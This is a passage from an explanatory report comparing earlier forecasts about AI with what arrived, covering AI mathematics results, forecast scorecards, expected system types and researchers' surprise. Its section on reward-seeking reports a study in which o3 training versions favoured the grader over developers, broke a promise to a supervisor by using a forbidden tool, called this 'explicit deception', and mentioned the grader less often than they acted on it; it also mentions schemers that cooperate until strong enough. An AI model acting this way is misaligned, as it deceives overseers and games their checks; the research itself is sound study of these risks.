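General language models later produced most of the research results too. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes how Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro the bare statement of an Erdős problem and got a solution. OpenAI says that almost all its October results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues point out that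 OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of those results, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

Binder describes the models' mathematical skill as "largely a side effect" of training that companies pay for because it makes the models useful for programming and other work. A typical solution costs roughly $110 in computing, but Binder estimates that the Navier–Stokes solution cost about $2.7 million.

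Lean was used afterwards, to check solutions. Binder puts the average cost of turning a solution into a formal proof at $940, more than eight times the cost of finding the solution. Language models had been bad at this translation. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a set of 26 textbooks Meta formalized in May 2026 was full of errors. By early September Anthropic's agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. AI therefore solved open problems before it could reliably produce formal proofs, contrary to any theory that it would need formal proof first.

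Binder found that explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-studied problems, compared with a quarter of the results that people had obtained over the previous decade. This contradicted what some people had suspected only a few months earlier, in mid-2026, that language models were mainly good at finding counterexamples, where a single clever construction can disprove a conjecture.

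All this is rather like what Hofstadter had wrongly expected of chess. The program that proves theorems will also talk about poetry.

### Ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published ten forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, two in each of five areas. For each area, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she thought had about a 20% chance. She scored the forecasts on 13 August.

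| Area | 80% task | By August | 20% task | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done, but possible by December |
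| Designing games | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

Several systems scored 42 out of 42 at the olympiad in July. It was less clear whether AI could produce a publishable paper, because it had proved publishable results but some readers doubted that it could explain them well enough to get them published. Cotra judged mathematics well ahead of the forecasts, games a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. The scoring relied heavily on two language models, which scored the birthday party differently.

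Cotra's probabilities imply that AI should manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of December, and it had managed three or four by mid-August, so the forecasts look good by a simple count. But two of the completed tasks, including the only hard one, were in mathematics. Cotra estimates that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted overall. That average is too low for mathematics and uninformative about wedding planning, where the obstacle seems to be the reliability and judgment needed to deal with caterers and guests for months.

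### Why theorems before laundry

Evolution is one explanation for this order. Another is that developers trained language models on text, and there is a great deal of text about mathematics but hardly any about how hard a hand should press on a wet towel. A third is that answers in mathematics are easy to check. Reinforcement learning needs a way to decide which results to reward, and a program can mark millions of numerical answers. The table applies these explanations to six tasks, and its entries are judgment calls.

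| Task | Recent in evolution | Plenty of text | Easy to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion chess | Yes | Yes, but Deep Blue hardly needed it | Yes | 1997 |
| A good school essay | Yes | Yes | No | 2023 |
| Famous open problems | Yes | Yes | Fairly | 2026 |
| Folding laundry | No | No | Fairly | Not yet |
| Organizing a wedding | Partly | Yes | No | Not yet |
| Counting objects in a picture | No | No | Yes | Usually right, not always |

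No single column matches all the results. Models learned to write essays early although no program can mark them reliably, so having plenty of text must have been enough. There is plenty of text about weddings too, but models still can't handle them. Counting is trivial to check, yet models still make mistakes. The evolution column matches best in this table, but it would have matched badly in 2021, when models wrote fluently and failed at arithmetic, even though the two skills are equally recent.

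Training on text and training on checkable answers together explain more than either does alone. Training on text made language models broadly but unreliably competent, and training on checkable answers then improved them faster in mathematics and programming than elsewhere. That would explain why they could write essays in 2023 but solved open problems three years later. It also fits Cotra's remark that AI has an advantage on tasks that are easy to specify. The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed by Wiblin, is impressed by the disproof of Erdős's conjecture but expects at least one blatant error per hour of conversation with a model, partly because of what developers optimise models for.

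This account has gaps too. A research proof in prose is much harder to mark than a numerical answer, and automatic checking of such proofs became dependable only in the summer of 2026, so some of the skill must have carried over from easier problems. Todd doubted that it would carry over that far. People also offer this account after the event, whereas Frey and Osborne wrote down their bottlenecks in advance, so we can check them and see that one was wrong.

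*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) covers the other end of the difficulty range, with 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated attempt and every close variant of a question, the average fell to 85.8%.

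Part of that fall comes from requiring four right answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, will do that only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and chose those where a failure would look absurd, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

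Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. This pattern fits Moravec's claim that perception is harder to build into computers than reasoning, although he was referring to the perceptual skills of a one-year-old, who could not have read the neon sign.

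## What form the systems took, against what was expected

Hofstadter's guess about chess programs took up a few lines of a long book. Other people described the machines they expected in far more detail, in research plans, company announcements and books. Few of these texts give firm dates, so they don't help much in judging how well the writers predicted the speed of progress. But they show where the writers thought a machine's abilities would come from, and often how they thought people would use it.

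### Knowledge that people type in

The journalist Robert Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, recalls that most people in AI at that time expected to have to build the meanings of words into a machine deliberately. Mainstream programs reasoned by manipulating symbols according to rules that people had to write. Wright assumed that meanings had to be built in even after interviewing Geoffrey Hinton, who wanted to build neural networks instead.

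That is a memory from more than forty years ago, but the projects of the period support it. Digital Equipment Corporation checked orders for its computers with XCON, a program made of thousands of hand-written rules. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to type in the common sense that people rarely write down. Two years later he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Cyc's staff eventually wrote tens of millions of rules and assertions, but Cyc still couldn't hold an ordinary conversation.

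Under this plan, specialists would interview a company's best employees, and the company would then buy a program for one trade. Moving to another trade would mean interviewing other people and writing more rules.

Language models start training without anything like a dictionary and learn to handle words just by predicting text. Hinton said in a 2018 lecture that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people". Wright doubts that even Hinton foresaw all of this in 1983.

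### Agents that learn by playing

By 2016 the leading AI labs had moved on from hand-written knowledge, and many of their researchers expected abilities to come from reinforcement learning in games and simulations. In June of that year OpenAI's founders published their technical goals, which were to build a household robot, build an agent that understood language, and get a single agent to play many different games. They wrote that existing methods could translate text and answer some questions, but that holding a conversation or following complex instructions would require new learning algorithms.

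That December OpenAI released Universe, a collection of more than a thousand games, websites and other programs. An agent would operate them as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. After enough practice, it was supposed to pick up unfamiliar programs quickly. OpenAI dropped Universe within two years, but the idea behind it lasted. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argued that an agent maximising reward in a rich enough environment could develop every ability we associate with intelligence, including language.

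A machine built this way would learn to act first and to talk later, when talking became useful. Its makers would presumably sell it as a worker, since it would be little use to anyone who only wanted to talk. The approach produced excellent game players, but a program that had mastered Go could not explain a move or write an email.

### Oracles, copied brains and services

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts very capable machines into four types. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues a broad, long-term objective without further orders. A tool is more like ordinary software, with no goals of its own. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander illustrates the first three with global warming. You could ask an oracle how best to stop it, tell a genie to send an angry letter to the coal industry,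 or create a sovereign (which he calls an agent) that wants to stop global warming and let it act on its own.

Bostrom discussed several routes to such a machine and did not commit to one. The book hardly mentions customers and is more concerned with a project that pulls so far ahead that its machine could shape the whole future.

The economist Robin Hanson was more specific. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes engineers scanning particular human brains in fine detail and running them as software. These emulations, or "ems", start with the skills of the people scanned. Employers hire copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and competition between copies pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running an em.

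Hanson expected this route to win because progress in AI seemed slow. He had asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years, and they typically said 5% to 10% of the way. At that pace, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total, which left plenty of time for brain scanning to get there first. His underestimate of the speed of AI progress therefore led him to expect the wrong kind of system.

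Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, published *Reframing Superintelligence* in January 2019. He expected companies to keep developing AI one task at a time, with AI itself doing more and more of the development. The result would be a collection of services that together could do anything, including create new services, without any single machine having to be a general-purpose agent. The following month, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could attempt several tasks it had not been specifically trained for.

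| Expected form | Source of its abilities | How people would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built knowledge | Rules written by specialists | A program for each trade |
| Game-trained agent | Trial and error in simulations | A worker or household robot |
| Oracle, genie, sovereign or tool | Left open | Under the control of a leading project |
| Brain emulation | Scans of particular people | Labour for hire |
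| Collection of services | Separate development for each task | Many specialised services |

Not all of these books were forecasts in the same sense. Bostrom mainly asked which type would be safest to build, and much of Hanson's book works out what would follow if emulations came first. Still, the books show which possibilities careful authors thought worth exploring, and none is mainly about a program that learns from the web and chats with the public.

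### What arrived

The systems that arrived were language models. Developers first train them on text written by people, then use reinforcement learning to teach them to work through long problems and use tools.

Language models could do many kinds of task before they could do them at an expert level. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it could translate, write verse, answer trivia and do short sums, but unevenly and not as well as a specialist. Chess and Go programs, by contrast, could already beat any human at a single game but could do nothing else. Language models did not reach expert performance in mathematics until years after GPT-3.

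OpenAI first sold developers access to GPT-3, charging by the amount of text, and in late 2022 it released a chatbot to the public. A student, a lawyer and a programmer could all use the same model, whereas Drexler's picture would suggest three different services. Drexler was closer on other points, since companies do rent out AI as a service and increasingly use it to develop more AI.

Hanson was right that copying people would be a quick way to get human skills, though developers copied the writing of millions of people instead of scanning brains. Companies have also been moving towards selling AI as labour for hire, as Hanson imagined. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis describes models working on their own for longer and developers increasingly judging them by their usefulness in real jobs. OpenAI aims to build an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028.

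### Why a text predictor fits none of the older types

In September 2022, about three months before ChatGPT, a pseudonymous researcher called janus published the essay *Simulators*. *Simulators* argues that models like GPT-3 are not agents, oracles, genies or tools, and that forcing them into those categories causes confusion.

Given a passage, a language model trained only to predict real text assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

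An oracle tries to give the right answer, but a model trained only to predict text continues the document it is given. If the document looks like a weak student's exam, a good prediction includes the student's mistakes. A genie obeys commands, but the model may continue a command with another, because instructions often come in lists. An agent has goals, but the model can write both sides of an argument between two characters who want opposite things. "Tool" also fits badly, because nobody designed the model for a particular job and some of the characters it writes pursue goals very competently.

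janus compares the network to the laws of physics. The same laws govern how rocks fall and how people go about their plans, and it makes no sense to ask which of the people the laws agree with. In the essay's terms the network is a simulator, and the characters and things in its text are simulacra. Questions about goals belong to the simulacra.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised an objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). A web page might give a very large number followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to make it. The writer could have started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy, but a model predicting the page from left to right has to factor the large number, which is extremely hard. Perfect prediction can therefore require more ability than the writer had, so it would be a mistake to think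 of the model as merely playing the writer. This is a good argument about how capable predictors could become, but it doesn't show that they are oracles or genies.

ChatGPT made one character, a helpful assistant, the default. The assistant behaves like an oracle when someone asks it a question and like a genie when someone gives it an order. With tools and a broad enough assignment, it begins to look like a small sovereign. Bostrom had treated these as alternative designs with different dangers, so a cautious lab might build an oracle and refuse to build a sovereign. A user can now switch between them by typing a different request.

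### People who took text prediction seriously

Some people had connected text prediction with intelligence long before GPT-3. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a passage and used their success rate to estimate how predictable English is. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.8, bits of information. Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, and attributed the difference to how much every speaker knows about the language without realising it.

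Predicting text and compressing it are essentially the same task, so better predictions produce smaller files. If a program gives the next word a probability of *p*, a compressor can store that word in about log₂(1/*p*) bits. A word with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. In 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test for AI, arguing that the best predictions would require knowledge of the world.

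In 2006, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter offered €50,000 to anyone who could compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia further than existing programs. The theory behind the Hutter Prize has held up very well, but the prize's rules led competitors away from large language models, the approach that worked. The size of an entry includes the program that unpacks the file, and that program has to run on modest hardware. A language model with billions of adjustable numbers takes up gigabytes, many times the size of the original text.

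The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), two and a half years before ChatGPT, that larger networks trained to predict would keep gaining general abilities, and that most experts were ignoring this. But Gwern was responding to GPT-3, so the essay was more an early reading of the evidence than a forecast of what form the systems would take. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario anticipated the chatbots, but by then developers had been paying for GPT-3 for about a year.

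The form was therefore imaginable, and a few people had thought about the central idea, text compression, for decades. This makes it harder to excuse the books of 2014 to 2019 on the grounds that nobody could have known. But anyone reading in 2014 would have had to pick text compression out of dozens of minority ideas about intelligence, most of which failed.

### Whether GPT-4 refuted the older worries about human values

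Earlier writers on AI worried that a machine would follow an instruction literally and miss what the person wanted. In Yudkowsky's 2007 parable, a man asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building, and an explosion throws her out, dead. His wish had left out almost everything he cared about. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

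GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could identify what was wrong with either plan. That year, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that people at MIRI should change their minds about part of the problem. They had said human values were very hard to write down in a form a machine could use. Barnett thought developers now had such a form, since they could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get roughly the judgment an ordinary decent person would give.

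The usual reply was that MIRI had always expected a clever machine to understand what people want, and that the difficulty was making it care. The written record supports this. MIRI's Rob Bensinger published an essay in 2013 called *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, and Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the machine might well understand what its programmers had meant and still pursue the goal they had given it. Barnett's claim is about specifying human values, which is a separate matter from whether a system would act on them. He says at the start of the post that he is not claiming MIRI thought AIs would fail to understand those values.

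Some readers accepted a version of Barnett's point that depends on timing. They had expected a machine to understand human values well only once it was too powerful to control, when its understanding would be no use to anyone. GPT-4 understood those values fairly well while it was still harmless, so developers could use its judgments in training later systems. Expecting the understanding to come later was, in this report's terms, an error of order.

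Others doubted that approximate moral judgment would be good enough for a powerful system. If a model misjudges one plan in 10,000, someone using it to choose between ten plans will almost never run into an error. But a system that searches a million plans for the one with the highest rating will come across about 100 that the model misjudges, and a terrible plan wrongly rated as wonderful may well be the one it selects. GPT-4's good answers to ordinary questions are no evidence about how reliable its judgment would be in such a search.

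Barnett seems right about people who expected that someone would have to write out human values by hand. They made the same assumption about morals that Wright remembers from 1983 about word meanings, and it failed for the same reason. Not everyone had assumed this. Drexler's 2019 report proposed training systems on existing text to predict what people would approve of. But GPT-4 did not settle whether a capable system will act on what it understands. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

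### Early, or wrong?

People who held the older view can argue that text prediction gave developers a quick start, but that the most useful systems will be agents, which developers make with reinforcement learning. Gwern had argued in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would replace tools because they would earn more money and learn faster. On this view, writers in the 2010s were describing a later stage of AI and were wrong only about the speed of progress.

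Without a date, the defence can never fail, because its supporters can always say that whatever hasn't happened yet will happen later. It becomes testable if it predicts that models will resemble the older picture more closely as developers apply more reinforcement learning. One feature of that picture is a system that behaves well because someone is checking, and would behave differently if it expected a different check.

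Researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research looked for this trend in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). The run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training, so these versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its work.

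A reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave the same as long as the grader and the developer have the same preferences. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and blog posts. One copy of a model was trained on documents saying, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. Another copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy used the style its own documents attributed to the grader, it was following the grader's preference over the developer's.

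They needed the conflict because an earlier test had failed. Its documents described only one party's preference, and models seemed to infer that everyone else shared it. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the company. The method identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please the user appeared to lean slightly towards the grader.

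Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the o3 versions sided with the grader more as training went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, so they weren't simply becoming more responsive to any authority in the documents. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

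| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise: (0.40 / 0.60) / (0.24 / 0.76) = 2.1. It multiplied the late version's odds by (0.87 / 0.13) / (0.09 / 0.91) = 68. The 9% rate is more revealing than the 87% rate because the late version was already breaking the promise at close to 87% before it saw any documents. Once it had learned that the grader wanted honesty, it broke the promise only 9% of the time, even though the same documents described the company's leadership as preferring a finished task.

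### Why training might produce this

A habit can spread during training even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to how closely it is associated with success. In a very small artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, the reward depended only on an answer's quality. Traits that tended to accompany good answers still became more common, and traits that accompanied poor answers became rarer.

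Suppose that 40% of a model's answers include reasoning about the grader, and that these answers get an average reward of 0.6 while the rest get 0.5. If each type of answer grows in proportion to its reward, the share that includes this reasoning after one round is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.30), or 44%. That share reaches about 80% after ten rounds if the advantage stays the same. Real training is messier, but a small, steady advantage can have a similar effect.

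Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a similar framework and predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work everywhere. If 100,000 practice runs are spread over ten types of task, a model has 10,000 chances to learn the tricks of each type. If they are spread over 10,000 types, it has only ten. In both cases, it has 100,000 chances to learn the habit of working out what the grader will reward. Developers are trying to make agents that can do many kinds of work, so the prediction is bad news if it holds for the largest models.

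### How far the evidence goes

Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, who co-wrote the o3 study, considers the matter largely settled, writing in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo probably had much less of this training than o3, so both results could be right. However, outsiders can check Olmo but not the unreleased versions of o3.

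Reinforcement learning can also improve behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good conduct in realistic situations and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered. This counts against the idea that the method produces bad behaviour whatever developers reward. It is weaker evidence against reward-seeking, because a model that optimises for its graders' approval would also do well on tests of good conduct. Running Højmark's test on those models would be more informative.

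Even a strong reward-seeker falls well short of Bostrom's sovereign, because it aims only to please whoever marks the current task, which requires no plan for the world. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek to please its grader for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and their method can't distinguish between these motives. Only a model protecting another goal would resemble the schemer in Bostrom's book, which cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several related motives and says real models are unlikely to have a clear-cut version of any of them.

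So the older picture was partly right, but early. Agents did come, reinforcement learning did produce them, and in at least one large training run it made a model prioritize passing the check over doing what its developers wanted. But training on text first made a difference even here. Meinke contrasts today's models with a well-known program from 2016 that learned to drive a boat in circles in a racing game, because hitting the same targets repeatedly scored more points than finishing. That program had no concept of being scored, while the late version of o3 could reason about what graders usually check because it had learned from text what graders are.

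That difference matters in practice because o3 reasons in English, which researchers can read. In one case, the model wrote that it planned to promise not to use the tool and then use it, and called this "explicit deception". But reading the reasoning doesn't catch everything. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of their attempts and acted to please it in 39% to 42%.

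## What researchers say surprised them

After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, several well-known researchers said publicly that AI had surprised them. Some meant that it had come sooner than they expected. Others were surprised by a particular ability, or by the sort of system that had it. At least one thought the technology was ordinary and that only the public found it revolutionary. Many of these statements mix surprise about the speed of progress with surprise about what actually happened, and a few can be checked against the same person's earlier publications.

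### Hofstadter

Douglas Hofstadter, who had guessed that champion chess programs would need general intelligence, was surprised partly by the speed of progress. In a 2023 podcast interview quoted by Planned Obsolescence, he said he had felt "it would be hundreds of years" before anything was even remotely like a human mind, and that the accelerating progress had "completely caught [him] off guard".

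Hofstadter was describing what he had believed when he started out, around 1960. GPT-4 came 63 years later. If it counts as remotely like a mind and "hundreds" of years means at least 200, his error was about −1.7 on the doubling scale. He called the experience traumatic, but his error was similar to the surveyed researchers' error about the Putnam competition.

He also said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He was wrong about what kind of system could do it. His description is incomplete, though, because each word a language model produces becomes part of its next input, which creates a loop over the course of an answer.

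Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than it sounds. He said his doubts had begun about 20 years earlier, and he had expressed them privately since at least 2014. He remained a critic in public. In June 2022 he published some of GPT-3's absurd answers in The Economist and called them "cluelessly clueless". After the podcast, he still thought it "a deep mistake" to treat such systems as perfectly reliable authorities about the world, according to The Decoder's *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI* (2023).

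### Three pioneers of neural networks

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. They knew the technology about equally well but reacted to it differently.

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once expected human-level AI in "a few decades" to a century, but now expected it within a few years to a couple of decades. He was mostly correcting his estimate of the speed of progress. If "a few" means three, the near end of his range moved from 30 years to three and the far end from 100 to 20.

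In *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, Bengio also wrote that the methods were not revolutionary in themselves, but that combining them with huge amounts of data and computing power had produced an unexpected "qualitative improvement". His example was that people in a text chat could now find it hard to tell whether they were talking to a machine. In the spoken version, he called this a "giant leap".

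A researcher surprised by an ability may have misjudged when it would arrive or what methods it would require. Bengio may have expected the same methods to produce fluent conversation later, in 2040 for example, or he may have expected conversation to require a new method. His emphasis on what ordinary methods could do suggests it was partly the latter, even though he helped invent those methods. According to Digital Journal, LeCun credits him with the first neural network language model, built about 20 years earlier.

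Bengio also made a new prediction about what form progress would take. He and LeCun thought AI still lacked some of the ingredients for reasoning, while Hinton thought researchers probably already had them all. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, a decades-old technique, to teach language models to reason. That seems to favour Hinton, although Bengio could reply that applying the technique to long written reasoning was the missing step.

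In *The Doomsday Invention*, a magazine profile of Nick Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) reports overhearing Hinton say that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". In May 2023, Hinton told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but obviously no longer thought so, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*.

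Hinton changed his mind because of the kind of system AI models are. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying he "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain. He now pointed out that models have far fewer connections than a brain but know perhaps a thousand times as much as one person, and that identical copies can share whatever any of them learns. Computers could copy information long before 2023, so this ability would not have been new to him, but it presumably mattered more once the models had learned something useful.

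Two years later Hinton was surprised again. "AI has developed even faster than I thought," he said in an April 2025 interview quoted by PPC Land. He also singled out agents, which he considered more dangerous than systems that only answer questions. That concern is about the kind of system rather than the speed of progress, but Bengio had already raised the possibility of agents in 2023, when he warned the Senate that it was fairly easy to turn ChatGPT into a system that acts on the internet.

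LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was much less impressed. He told reporters and executives in January 2023 that ChatGPT was "well put together" but used familiar techniques, according to *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. He thought only the public saw it as a revolution.

The record supports LeCun on the techniques. The Decoder notes that Google invented the type of network ChatGPT uses in 2017, and that OpenAI was already training models on human feedback before ChatGPT. LeCun also said he had advocated self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from raw data without human labels, since before OpenAI existed. In May 2015, about six months before OpenAI's launch, he, Bengio and Hinton wrote in Nature that they expected learning without labels to become far more important.

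LeCun was less successful at predicting what those techniques could do. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a model trained only on text would never learn this, however powerful it was. GPT-4 came out 14 months later and could answer questions about situations like this. Bengio named LeCun in his testimony as one of those who had moved their predicted dates earlier, so LeCun may have misjudged the speed of progress too.

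### Mathematicians on the results of 2026

Sixteen months before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, Daniel Litt asked whether such a proof was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025). He was writing in July 2025, after AI had reached gold level at the olympiad.

Litt's reasons were that Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years, and that AI was still poor at long-term planning. He added that some or all of these obstacles might disappear soon. He gave no date, so nobody can grade the remark as a forecast, and a proof can arrive without clear signs beforehand that it was coming.

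In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not expect the techniques Claude had used on the Riemann hypothesis to lead to a full proof. The hypothesis is that infinitely many points, known as zeros, all lie on one line. Claude had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on that line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic's prediction covered only those techniques, so it was right if the November proof used different ones. But it was also easy to misread as a prediction that no proof was near.

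People had anticipated a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but forecasters expected it much later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that only a week earlier, forecasters had put the proof in 2035. Yudkowsky also said that, over three decades, people had named this problem more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

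The proof's form was more unusual. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper. Over the preceding summer, language models had mostly written proofs in prose and used Lean to check them, but the most famous result came out in Lean first.

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers expressed two kinds of surprise when discussing ten problems that OpenAI's model had solved. One of the problems was a major one in Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* quotes him as saying that he "didn't necessarily expect to see [it] solved" in his lifetime. That surprise concerns the speed of mathematics as a whole, since he had not counted on people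 solving the problem either. His other observation, that almost all the most celebrated AI results were counterexamples, concerns the kind of result.

Gowers was describing only the most celebrated results, so his remark doesn't conflict with Binder's later count, in which counterexamples were a minority. But the remark would have misled anyone who thought it described everything AI had done in mathematics.

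In 2000, Gowers predicted a golden age in which computers would do "the boring bits" for mathematicians, followed by much greater changes during the century, according to The Decoder. He thought the golden age would be short. He seems to have been right about the order of events. A team at Carnegie Mellon University announced in April 2026 that the golden age was just beginning, and by August AI was solving problems that Gowers considered among the most important in their fields.

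Other mathematicians have remarked on how AI reaches its results. Earlier attempts at one of Paul Erdős's problems from 1966 had all started by translating it into the language of probability. OpenAI's GPT solved it without doing so, though Terence Tao told Nature that the solution still implied a link between the numbers and probability. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, whose grant pays him to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, stressed that Claude's formalization, which took 11 days, contained no new mathematics, so the surprise was how quickly it did a task that people already knew how to do.

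### Memory and selection

In 2015, Hinton said AI would not be achieved before 2070. In 2023, he recalled having thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Joshua Rothman, who interviewed him that year, said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that between the 1980s and the 2000s Hinton had thought it would take perhaps 100 years to reach the AI of 2023. These accounts may all be accurate, because they concern different events and Rothman was describing an earlier period. But only the 2015 forecast was written down at the time, so hindsight bias could have affected the other two.

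Even the 2015 remark leaves out most of what someone would need to judge it as a prediction. Someone who expects full AI in 2070 might expect a fluent chatbot in 2025 or in 2065. As far as the record shows, nobody asked Hinton in 2015 when he expected one, and an answer in 2023 would have been a guess about what he used to think. Planned Obsolescence notes that machine learning researchers rarely register predictions, and calls their later statements "anecdata".

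Testimony is also a poor guide to how common a surprise was. A famous scientist is more likely to make news by changing his mind than by getting roughly what he expected. Suppose progress surprises 100 out of 1,000 researchers, and 10 of those 100 give interviews about it, along with 9 of the other 900. More than half the interviews would report surprise, although only a tenth of the researchers were surprised.

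Ajeya Cotra writes in the same Planned Obsolescence post that many academics told her in private conversations that GPT-4's programming and reasoning had surprised them, even after they had used ChatGPT. She heard this in her work as a grantmaker, and the people who talk to a grantmaker may not be typical either.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Bengio and Hofstadter both said that many other people had been surprised too, but they could only estimate how others had reacted. A survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language, shows how inaccurate such estimates can be.

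*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then guessed what percentage of active NLP researchers would agree. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the main NLP venues in the previous three years.

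| Statement | Average guess | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 49% | 51% |
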